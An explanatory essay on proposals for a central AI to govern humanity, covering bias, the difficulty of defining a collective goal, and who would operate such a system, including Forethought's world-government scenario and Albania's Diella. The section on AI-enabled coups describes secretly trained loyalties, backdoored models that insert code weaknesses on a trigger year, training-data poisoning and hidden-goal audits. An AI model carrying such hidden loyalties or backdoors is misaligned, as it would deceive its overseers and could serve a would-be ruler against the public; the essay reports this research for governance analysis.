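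A central AI's bias would add up across the many decisions it made. Suppose an authority sets a relief budget by totaling damage estimates for 100 floods. The official's total would be 200 too high on average, with noise of 60, because random errors partly cancel out across the floods. The AI's total would be 400 too high on average, with noise of 10. Although the AI would be better at estimating the damage from a single flood, it would be much worse at setting the budget.

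A supporter could reply that a steady bias is easy to correct. Once engineers know that the AI overestimates by 4, they can subtract 4 from every estimate, which would cut its error from 17 to 1. This argument works well for flood estimates, because someone eventually counts the damaged homes, but it is weaker for decisions where nobody finds out the right answer.

Combining people with the AI could work even better if they are biased in opposite directions. If the group of nine underestimated by 2 while the AI overestimated by 4, the average of their estimates would have a bias of 1 and an error of 2.25. Kraishan's framing results suggest that people and models may sometimes have opposite biases, though nobody has shown that this reliably happens in political decisions.

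### What would settle the claim

Most of these experiments compare models with an ideal answer or with ordinary volunteers. A better test would give the same cases to individual officials, groups of officials who discuss them as they normally would, and several AI systems. The cases would come from many countries and have outcomes researchers could later measure, such as the cost of a railway or the number of people who take up a benefit.

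Some cases would appear in two versions that differed only in wording, language or the opinion of the person asking. Others would swap the names of two countries but keep every relevant fact the same. Researchers could then measure bias and noise separately for each official, group and AI.

Human bias would be harder to measure precisely because human judgments are noisier. Estimating an official's bias to within 0.2 either way would take about 3,500 cases if the official's noise were 6, while an AI with noise of 1 would need about 100. If AI systems had less total error than the groups and did not consistently favour any country or political side, that would strongly support the claim that they are less biased. If they did better than only the individual officials, that would be a reason to give each official an AI adviser, but not to replace a parliament.

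A forecasting contest could not settle who should pay for a carbon price. Researchers could still check whether an AI recommends the same policy when asked in Hindi and in German, but an AI that favoured Germany in both languages would pass.

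## Can a single goal for humanity be defined?

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies, and an AI has forecast how each would affect incomes. Policy A would raise average income by 4 per cent but cut the incomes of the poorest by 2 per cent. Policy B would raise average income by only 1 per cent and the incomes of the poorest by 3 per cent. The AI could score each policy by giving the poorest a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and giving the average the rest, 1 − *w*:

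- **Policy A:** 4 × (1 − *w*) − 2 × *w* = 4 − 6*w*
- **Policy B:** 1 × (1 − *w*) + 3 × *w* = 1 + 2*w*

The scores are equal when *w* is 3/8. A is better when *w* is lower, and B is better when it is higher. More data could make the income forecasts more accurate, but it would not show what *w* should be.

The AI could ask people to choose a weight, but it would still need a rule for combining their answers. If three citizens choose 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.4, which favours B, but the median is 0.3, which favours A. The AI could instead infer a weight from a country's past taxes and benefits, but it would then copy the priorities of earlier governments, including any that voters now want to change.

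### Helbing's objection to optimisation

The physicist Dirk Helbing thinks the search for the right goal is a mistake. In *DIGITAL REVOLUTION AT A CRITICAL POINT* (2019), he argues that an optimiser has to put all outcomes on one scale to tell better from worse, and that one scale drastically oversimplifies the world. He blames the climate crisis on governments' choice of national income per person as their goal. He doubts that another goal would do better, because people who pursue one goal neglect the others until one of those becomes a bigger problem than the one they were trying to solve.

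In Edge's *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, Helbing says optimisation would require people to know the right goal and the world to be simple, predictable and slow to change. He thinks none of these conditions holds.

This is a strong objection to a planner that considers only one statistic. But a formula can include many goals, as the one above includes two, and it can also include limits. A rule to raise average income without cutting the incomes of the poorest would exclude policy A, whatever the value of *w*. McEvoy gives an early example of planning with several goals. In the 1970s, the American analyst Ralph Keeney compared plans for Mexico City's airport by cost, noise, the number of people they would displace and other effects. Officials decided how much weight each effect got, and families under the flight path might have given more to noise.

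Helbing's warning still applies to goals that nobody thinks of including. Around 1930, chemists looking for a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison people developed CFCs, which met both goals. Scientists did not warn until 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Even a planner with fifty goals in 1930 would probably not have included protecting the ozone layer.

Helbing would replace the optimiser with sensors and local incentives that reward several goals at once. He compares this to evolution, which tries many things and lets the better ones spread. But someone would have to decide how much to pay for reducing noise and how much for reducing emissions, and the ratio between those payments would set the relative weight of the two goals. What spreads fastest also isn't always good for people, as cigarettes show. Like Ostrom's overlapping authorities, his scheme has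 the advantage that different cities could try different weights.

### Does the AI only have to do better than people?

McEvoy accepts that people will disagree about outcomes. If an AI recommended closer ties with a formerly hostile country, some would see a step towards peace and others a dangerous alliance that could drive away old friends. She replies that the AI only has to make better decisions than the small groups of people who make them now, not find the best policy.

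This works when one option is better in every way. Suppose policy C would raise average income by 0.5 per cent and the incomes of the poorest by 2 per cent. Policy B would raise both by more, so if an official chose C and the AI chose B, the AI did better. If the official chose A instead, nobody could say who did better without first choosing *w*.

Clear improvements also become rarer as the number of goals grows. If each of two policies is equally likely to be better for any given goal, independently of the other goals, one policy will be better for both of two goals half the time. With ten goals, one policy will be better for all of them in only one case in 512. Real goals often go together, as when clean air improves both health and productivity, so the true chance would be higher. But a world authority would have to consider nearly two hundred countries, and few important policies would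 be best for every one.

### Voting for the goal

The obvious way to find out what humanity wants is to hold a vote. Suppose three equally large blocs have to decide how to spend a world fund:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sea walls | Vaccines | Solar power |
| 2 | Vaccines | Solar power | Sea walls |
| 3 | Solar power | Sea walls | Vaccines |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer sea walls to vaccines, blocs 1 and 2 prefer vaccines to solar power, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer solar power to sea walls. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the fund pays for, two-thirds of voters would prefer the same alternative. If the world voted on two options at a time and dropped the loser, the winner would depend on the order of the votes, so an AI that set the order could choose the winner without changing any votes.

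The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes far beyond this method of voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he considered every procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one. If there are more than two options, no procedure can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
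- **Social ordering:** It always ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

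Voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the three blocs show. Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids cycles but fails the last condition. Suppose three people rank sea walls first, vaccines second and solar power third, while two rank vaccines first, solar power second and sea walls third. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, vaccines win by 7 points to 6. If solar power drops out, sea walls win by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about sea walls or vaccines. So whoever draws up the list of options can also influence the result.

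Some political theorists conclude that the "will of the people" is an illusion. Others think Arrow asked for too much, and the problem does not arise for some decisions. If everyone has an ideal carbon price and prefers prices closer to it, majority voting will choose the middle voter's ideal. The same method would choose 0.3 in the survey of three citizens, and therefore policy A.

Another way around Arrow's result is to consider how strongly people prefer the options, not just how they rank them. A million commuters might each save a minute from a road that destroys one farmer's home, and rankings would show only that a million people favor the road and one opposes it. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include such information. But someone would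 still have to decide how many saved minutes are worth a home, and people would have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

A vote also can't decide who gets to vote in it. One vote per person would give India and China together more than a third of the world's votes, while one vote per country would give Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people as much say as India.

### What people would want if they knew more

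In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal based on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we would like to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would realise that he really wants box B.

An AI would make the same kind of prediction for everyone on Earth, including how people would influence one another, and act where the predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three difficulties. A person's wishes might develop in many different ways (spread), contradict one another (muddle), or end up so far from what the person now thinks that the person could not understand them (distance).

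A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so the result would not be a majority vote. The AI would also need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would have to stop and call a programmer, or shut down, instead of guessing.

The idea is attractive partly because people with opposing values could accept the method before anyone knew the result. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to settle it by experiment. The method also leaves room for moral progress, whereas a superintelligence given a fixed goal by the ancient Greeks might still be pursuing their ideal of glorious death in battle.

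Where people's wishes would not converge, the AI should leave matters alone. Arbital's example is pizza toppings, which people can choose for themselves. But a world authority can't leave the carbon price alone, because having no price is also a choice, and it favours coal exporters over people on low-lying islands. The same difficulty affects the choice between policies A and B. If some people choose a low *w* because they wrongly believe that growth always reaches the poorest, learning the facts might bring everyone closer to agreement. If people would still disagree after learning all the facts, the method would not supply a weight.

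Knowledge may also give people new goals. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a simulated grid of cells. Better advice about hunting would not have led the hunter-gatherer to the computer scientist's goal. If knowledge does create new goals, the goal an AI works out for humanity may depend on what knowledge it adds to its model of people, and in what order.

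Even the rule for combining wishes could be dangerous. One suggestion was a bargain among everyone's interests, with a random person getting control if there was no agreement. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the random choice would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore give the cruel 1 per cent all the world's resources to avoid it. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build the system.

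If the programmers could reject the result, they could keep adjusting the method until it gave the answer they wanted, but if they could not, an AI with a programming error might rule the world. Arbital recommends the goal only for people who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with a complicated target, and not for the first advanced AI.

### Asking the public to write the principles

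A more practical approach is to ask the public what principles an AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. Only about half of the public's ideas overlapped with the company's own principles, so the exercise changed the list considerably. But it covered only one country, and almost everyone can support a principle such as fairness while disagreeing about what is fair.

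An experiment by Google DeepMind suggests why such agreement can mislead. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented imaginary people and drafted rules for groups of AI systems. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget between four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. The results varied more, and there was a greater risk that someone would be dissatisfied.

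Next, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting such a budget. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then decided alone. People liked this last method least, though they did not dislike it, and it is the closest of the three to a central AI.

Taking part also changed what people wanted. After the direct discussion, the average person moved 15.4 per cent of the budget to different priorities, compared with 13.9 per cent after an agent's discussion. People may have learned something useful, but the finding makes it harder to assume that the public already has a goal for an AI to measure.

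The process could also favour people who knew how to use it. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. In a worldwide consultation, people with good technical advice could use such tricks to shift the goal for everyone else.

### The "Democratic AI" experiment

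DeepMind had earlier tested whether an AI could discover a rule that people would vote for. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal number each, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them in a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them.

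Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and the others put in everything they have, 2 coins each. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three traditional ones, which would divide the money as follows:

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule against this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
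| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins each player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal shares reward players who contribute nothing, so contributions fall. The libertarian rule preserves the original inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player would finish this round with 7.5 coins, fewer than she started with, so she has little reason to contribute.

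The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained an AI to design a rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players, and tested the rule on new people. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule mostly rewarded players according to the share of their coins they contributed, but gave them almost nothing if they contributed less than about half.

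This rule won a majority against all three traditional rules. It also won 62.4 per cent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. But it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule when the players' starting coins were most unequal.

The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular compromise that people had not thought of. The researchers chose the AI's goal, which was to maximise votes, although they said their method spared them from making that choice. In a game with one rich player and three poorer ones, this goal favours whatever suits the poorer three. In a society where most people are comfortable, it could harm a poor minority. The players were all in Britain or the United States, stood to earn at most £8, and did not know which rules came from an AI.

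*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra et al., 2022) objects to the project's name and describes the work as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. The objection has merit, since the players could not debate the rules or propose their own. Koster and colleagues themselves said their results do not support government by AI.

### Later experiments with other goals

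*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later DeepMind study in which an AI had a different goal, to maximise players' total earnings. The AI shared out a common pool, which survived only if players returned some of what they received. Players earned much more than under three simple rules. The AI cut off those who gave nothing back, but usually for only a few rounds.

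The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied the AI's main strategy. When the pool was nearly full, everyone received similar amounts, and when it was low, most went to those who had given back the most. An improved version of the AI produced higher total earnings than this rule, but also more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The AI had achieved its goal, but that goal was not quite what the players wanted. Part of their preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the AI's goal.

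Researchers can also build a strange preference into a formula without meaning to. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the "AI Economist", which set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Under that formula, a 1 per cent rise in productivity makes up for a fall of about 1 per cent in equality. The AI recommended taxing extra income at more than 50 per cent for everyone, and at up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Few voters would accept these rates, even though the formula sounds fair.

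Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people may try to mislead an AI if they know it will learn from their choices. Simulated elections raise the problem of minorities again. In one run of *LLM Economist* (2025), three AI agents voted each year on which of them would set taxes. Two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) moves the problem of sharing a pool to a network, in which each simulated player exchanges resources only with its neighbours. This resembles a world of separate countries more than a single group of four does. But the researchers chose cooperation and sustainability as the AI's goals, so the study is more about how to reach a goal than how to find one.

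### What would count as progress

A government may not need an exact goal. To choose between policies A and B, people only have to agree whether the weight is above or below 3/8. If almost everyone's weight were between 0.5 and 0.7, almost everyone could support B without agreeing on a number. An AI adviser could discard options like C, which are worse on every measure, and show which weights would favour each of the others. Researchers could test this method on a few hundred past decisions by international bodies. If most of those decisions had the same answer under nearly all the weights people hold, the lack of a shared goal would matter much less than critics suppose. If the method settled questions about technical standards but not about wars or taxes, a central AI would still have no goal for the decisions that matter most.

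They could also check whether people's weights are stable by asking the same people, in many countries, to vote on policies and divide a budget, then repeat both tasks six months later. If a typical person's *w* was 0.2 by one method and 0.6 by the other, an AI trained on the answers would mostly be learning how the method affects people's answers.

A small experiment could test Yudkowsky's idea. Two teams would separately build AI systems to predict how members of a citizens' assembly would change their minds after a week of evidence and argument, then compare the predictions with what the members decided. If the predictions were wrong, or the two teams' systems disagreed, there would be little reason to trust the systems to predict what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. Accurate predictions over a week would not show that the systems could predict that far ahead.

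## Who would run the system?

Even if humanity agreed on a goal, someone would have to program it into the AI, keep the system running and pay for its electricity. Unless something prevents it, the AI's power would belong to the people who own and maintain it. They have personal ambitions and families, which supporters say an AI ruler would not.

### The people behind the machine

Suppose a central AI sets the world carbon price. Engineers could change the price by retraining the model, an administrator could change it by editing the model's standing instructions, and a statistics office could change it by revising the emissions figures the model uses. An official could get a different price by rewording the question, and the owner of the data centre could turn the system off. None of these people would need to hold political office, and a steelmaker paying the charge might see the new price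 but not what changed it.

Something similar happened on a small scale in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that made one country's carbon price 3 per cent too high.

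Control can also be split between several organisations, some of them abroad. Jukni points out in *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a state can use AI widely while foreigners control the models, chips and cloud services it depends on. For example, a state agency manages Albania's AI "minister", Diella, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. An update written in California could therefore change how part of the Albanian government works, even if nobody at either company had considered Albania.

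The most valuable part of such a system is the file containing the trained model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or retrain it towards other goals. A treaty could name a hundred countries as joint owners, but if only one held the weights and the chips, the other ninety-nine would depend on its goodwill.

### Five possible operators

| Operator | Who could change the goals? | Who could stop it? | Who is left out? |
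|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Executives and senior engineers | The board, the staff or the home government | Almost everyone except large shareholders |
| One government | The leader and the agency in charge | Courts, parliament or rival states | Everyone in other countries |
| A coalition of democracies | A board of member governments | Members that control chips, weights or data centres | People in countries outside the coalition |
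| A body of all states | Whatever majority its rules require | The same majority, or any state with a veto | People whose governments do not represent them |
| Nobody | The makers, until launch | Perhaps nobody | Everyone after launch |

People with the legal right to stop a company may be unable to exercise that right. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees' power was a kind of check, but they used it to overrule the board, whose job was to supervise the company, and no voter or customer had a say. Forethought warns that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, conspire with it or ignore it.

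A government at least has courts, a parliament and perhaps elections to restrain it, but only if they keep some power of their own. A president who could use the AI to write laws, monitor opponents and direct the police would have less need to persuade anyone. Even the best-run national project would leave out most of humanity, since India, the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's people.

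A coalition of democracies would include more people and let the governments watch one another. A body of all states would go further, but much would depend on its voting rule. Under one vote per country, as in the United Nations General Assembly, countries with less than 5 per cent of the world's population could form a majority. A veto for the great powers would prevent that, but would let any of them block a correction that everyone else wanted. Many governments also don't represent their citizens. A seat for North Korea's government, for example, would give ordinary North Koreans little influence.

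Removing the human operator would not necessarily avoid these problems. Goertzel now favours AI that no single owner directs, but someone still has to write the software, and systems that supposedly run themselves have turned out to have people in charge in an emergency. In 2016 an attacker took about 50 million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency ether from an investment fund that ran on automatic contracts. Many users had believed that the code was final, but the developers wrote a new version of the ledger that returned the money, and most of the network adopted it. This showed that a small group could propose a rule change and get it adopted. If an AI truly had no operator, nobody could correct a mistake in its goals this way.

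### Forethought's unplanned world government

The world might never get to choose between these operators. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which it published in January 2026, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it:

1. Someone has to decide which goals and rules the AGI follows. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve any changes.
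2. If AGI rapidly speeds up AI research, superintelligence soon follows.
3. The project then gains such a large lead that it could dominate the rest of the world, unless others quickly intervene.
4. For a time, the project alone decides what happens next. It could give power back, for example by publishing the model, but only if it chose to.

In the third step, Forethought imagines a project that could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage their attempts to catch up. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. The argument also requires the project not to depend on outsiders. If it needed foreign factories to make its chips, or if rivals were only a few months behind, other countries would have time to bargain.

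Forethought thinks a company is less likely to become a world government than a single country's government or a coalition, because the company's home state has far more force and could monitor it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips until it shared its AI model's weights. A coalition would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power and fewer opponents, and might control the whole chip supply chain.

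Forethought still prefers the coalition, and its main reason is fear of autocracy. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Taking the possibility of an accidental world government seriously, it argues, makes six features more desirable:

- Governments lead the project, not a company.
- Several governments share control.
- The members are democracies.
- The arrangement is temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years.
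- Members have fixed votes of different sizes.
- Countries outside receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

Forethought describes the note as work in progress from a line of research it doesn't plan to continue, and holds its recommendations weakly. It claims that the world government scenario makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, but doesn't conclude that they are best after weighing everything else, such as speed or safety.

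### Why the votes would be fixed and unequal

If every citizen had one vote, a country could gain power by adding citizens. Forethought expects this to become possible soon after AGI, through digital people or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. In a coalition where countries A and B each have 200 million people and C has 100 million, C would start with 20 per cent of the votes. If C created 400 million digital citizens, it would have 500 million of the coalition's 900 million people and could outvote the other two together. If each country's share of the votes were fixed at the start, C would stay at 20 per cent.

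But suppose C's population reached 500 million through ordinary births and immigration over many decades. With fixed votes, a citizen of A would then have five times the voting power of a citizen of C, because A would have twice as many votes as C and two-fifths as many people. Forethought accepts this tension. Regular renegotiation would ease it, but A and B would have to agree to give up some of their advantage.

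Giving every country the same number of votes would be unfair in a different way, since around a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Forethought adds that unequal votes would make the project more acceptable to the US government.

A member's share of the votes may not reflect its power, however. If A had 40 per cent, B 40 and C 20, any two of them could form a majority, so C would be as powerful as the others despite having half as many votes. If A had 51 per cent, B and C could never outvote it, and the coalition would work much like a national project run by A. The United States has a large majority of the computing power that companies use for advanced AI, so allotting votes by computing power would probably give it a majority, while allotting them by population would not.

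The rule for stopping the AI could differ from the rule for changing its goals. Suppose a coalition has five members, and each has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wrongly voting to halt the AI. If the AI really did go wrong, each would have a 60 per cent chance of noticing. If they judged independently, the results would be:

| Votes needed to halt the AI | Chance of a mistaken halt in a year | Chance of halting an AI that has gone wrong |
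|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 99% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 91% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 68% |

With these invented numbers, requiring a majority would leave almost a third of failures unstopped, and letting two members halt the AI looks like the best compromise. But if all five members relied on the same monitoring report, either all of them would notice a failure or none would, and the chance of halting a faulty AI would be 60 per cent under every rule.

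### Objections to the coalition

Forethought prefers the design it thinks outsiders would find hardest to restrain. That preference makes sense only if members can restrain one another. If the data centres were all in Texas and Americans ran them, a Dutch vote against a change of goals might count for very little. The Netherlands would have more influence through ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, but existing chips would keep working without new machines. Members would need something they could physically withhold, such as part of the key that unlocks the weights.

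Excluding non-democracies is the most controversial proposal. Forethought argues that worldwide democratic control would require the United States to give up so much power that it would probably refuse, and might then build AGI alone. It also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding one-person rule. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all 8 billion multiplies it by only another 80.

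This way of counting gives almost no weight to the people left out. By the same measure, letting nine more people share power with a dictator is as great an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to 8 billion. If the aim is to include a wide range of moral views, the first few million people may well add more than the next few billion. But if the aim is to give people a say in what governs them, each excluded person has the same complaint, and a coalition of a billion people would exclude about 7 billion.

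Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 per cent did. This is some reason to fear that a global vote would favour authoritarian rule. But people who want a strong leader at home may still object to a foreign one.

Time limits have worked in international projects before. Forethought's example is Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American member about 61 per cent of the votes. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973 and gave the American member a smaller share. The United States had good reason to compromise because it needed other countries to build ground stations and send calls through the satellites. A project that could automate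 the economy and disarm its rivals might not need anyone's cooperation when its term ended.

Countries outside the project would also see this danger. Forethought expects some might steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or bomb the project's data centres. Sharing medicines and income could make them less hostile, but it is hard to see what would make a promise to respect their sovereignty credible. Letting them keep something the project needed would be a stronger guarantee. The project could then no longer dominate them, which perhaps should be the aim.

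### How a small group could seize power

An unplanned world government would at least start out under the control of whoever openly ran the project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could deliberately use AI to seize power. They argue that the need for other people has always limited would-be dictators. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament building, where the coup's opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

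If a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of 10). If the commanders were replaced by ten copies of one AI, each also 80 per cent likely to obey, the copies would probably all respond to the order in the same way, so the chance that all ten obey would be close to 80 per cent. Training the AI to obey the leader more reliably would raise that chance further.

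Davidson and colleagues describe three main dangers. A head of state or chief executive could openly make AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that appear to serve an institution, and those systems could pass it on if they helped build their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

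A central AI would create the last of these conditions by design. Whoever ran it would control the world's most capable system for planning and enforcement, and the proposal leaves no comparable system to oppose it. Good rules might still prevent the other two conditions, but the people responsible for them would need a way to detect a hidden loyalty.

Researchers have shown that hidden behaviour is possible in principle. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A later study by Anthropic and British researchers found that planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to make models of several sizes produce nonsense when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Producing nonsense is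 much simpler than assisting a coup, and neither study shows that anyone has built a secret loyalty into a deployed system.

In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of auditors to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. This is encouraging for a coalition whose members can all inspect the system, but the public would normally only be able to talk to it, like the team that failed.

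Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. Refusing is straightforward if a general asks for help arresting parliament. After a disputed election, however, each side may accuse the other of attempting a coup, and an AI that refused to help one side could decide who becomes president.

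A ruler might also become independent of the public without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, people dissatisfied with their government could no longer pressure it by striking or refusing to serve. This could happen under any of the five operators, including one that voters chose.

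### Diella's appointment

Albania is the best-known example of a government giving an AI an official position. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI called Diella as a minister and described it as immune to bribes, threats and favouritism (Tirana Times, 2025). In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar promised decisions without prejudice, discrimination or nepotism. The opposition protested so loudly that parliament's speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes.

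The promise addressed irregular tenders, a problem the European Commission repeatedly mentions in its reports on Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes Andi Hoxhaj, a corruption expert at King's College London, who thought Diella "worth exploring" if it could help. Standard procedures might give officials fewer opportunities to favour their friends. Diella's earlier work offered some support for this idea. *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that draws on the New York Times, explains that Diella helped people apply for public services online, replacing a system in which they had bribed officials for faster documents and appointments.

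Diella had a minister's title but no ministry, staff or budget of its own. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. ABC Color reports that the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions, so a construction firm that lost a tender unfairly might not know whom to sue.

### The agency behind it

AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for the Information Society, built Diella and runs it along with much of the state's other digital infrastructure. In December 2025 the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest.

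The accusations concern the kind of tenders Diella was supposed to clean up. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have seized assets worth about €40 million.

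These are accusations, and by mid-August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The High Court later eased the restrictions on the former director. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported in October that she had to check in with the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country.

ABC Color found no sign that Diella had played a part in any wrongdoing, and IntelliNews says that the contracts to develop it were not among the suspect tenders. The investigation therefore does not show that an AI can be corrupted, but it does raise doubts about whether an AI would have prevented what prosecutors describe. Prosecutors suspect that officials favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria for the tenders, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. An AI that scored every bid perfectly against those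 criteria would have chosen the same companies and made the result look fair.

### A minister with no clear job

In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that nobody outside the government could say exactly what Diella did in public tenders, ABC Color reports. The head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, told the network that the project was still being developed and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and name.

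The minister has the face of the actress Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to let the government use her face and voice for an online assistant but not for a minister. According to the German broadcaster DW, she asked a court to stop the government from using them and is seeking €1 million in damages. The government denies misusing her likeness.

The opposition Democratic Party meanwhile challenged the appointment itself, arguing that the constitution does not allow the president to create a new kind of ministry by decree. In November 2025 the Constitutional Court agreed to consider the case in a full session, as NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reported. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the challenge by a majority. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) explains that the 39 lawmakers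 who brought the case lacked legal standing in this kind of dispute, and that the decrees were not general rules of the kind the court could review.

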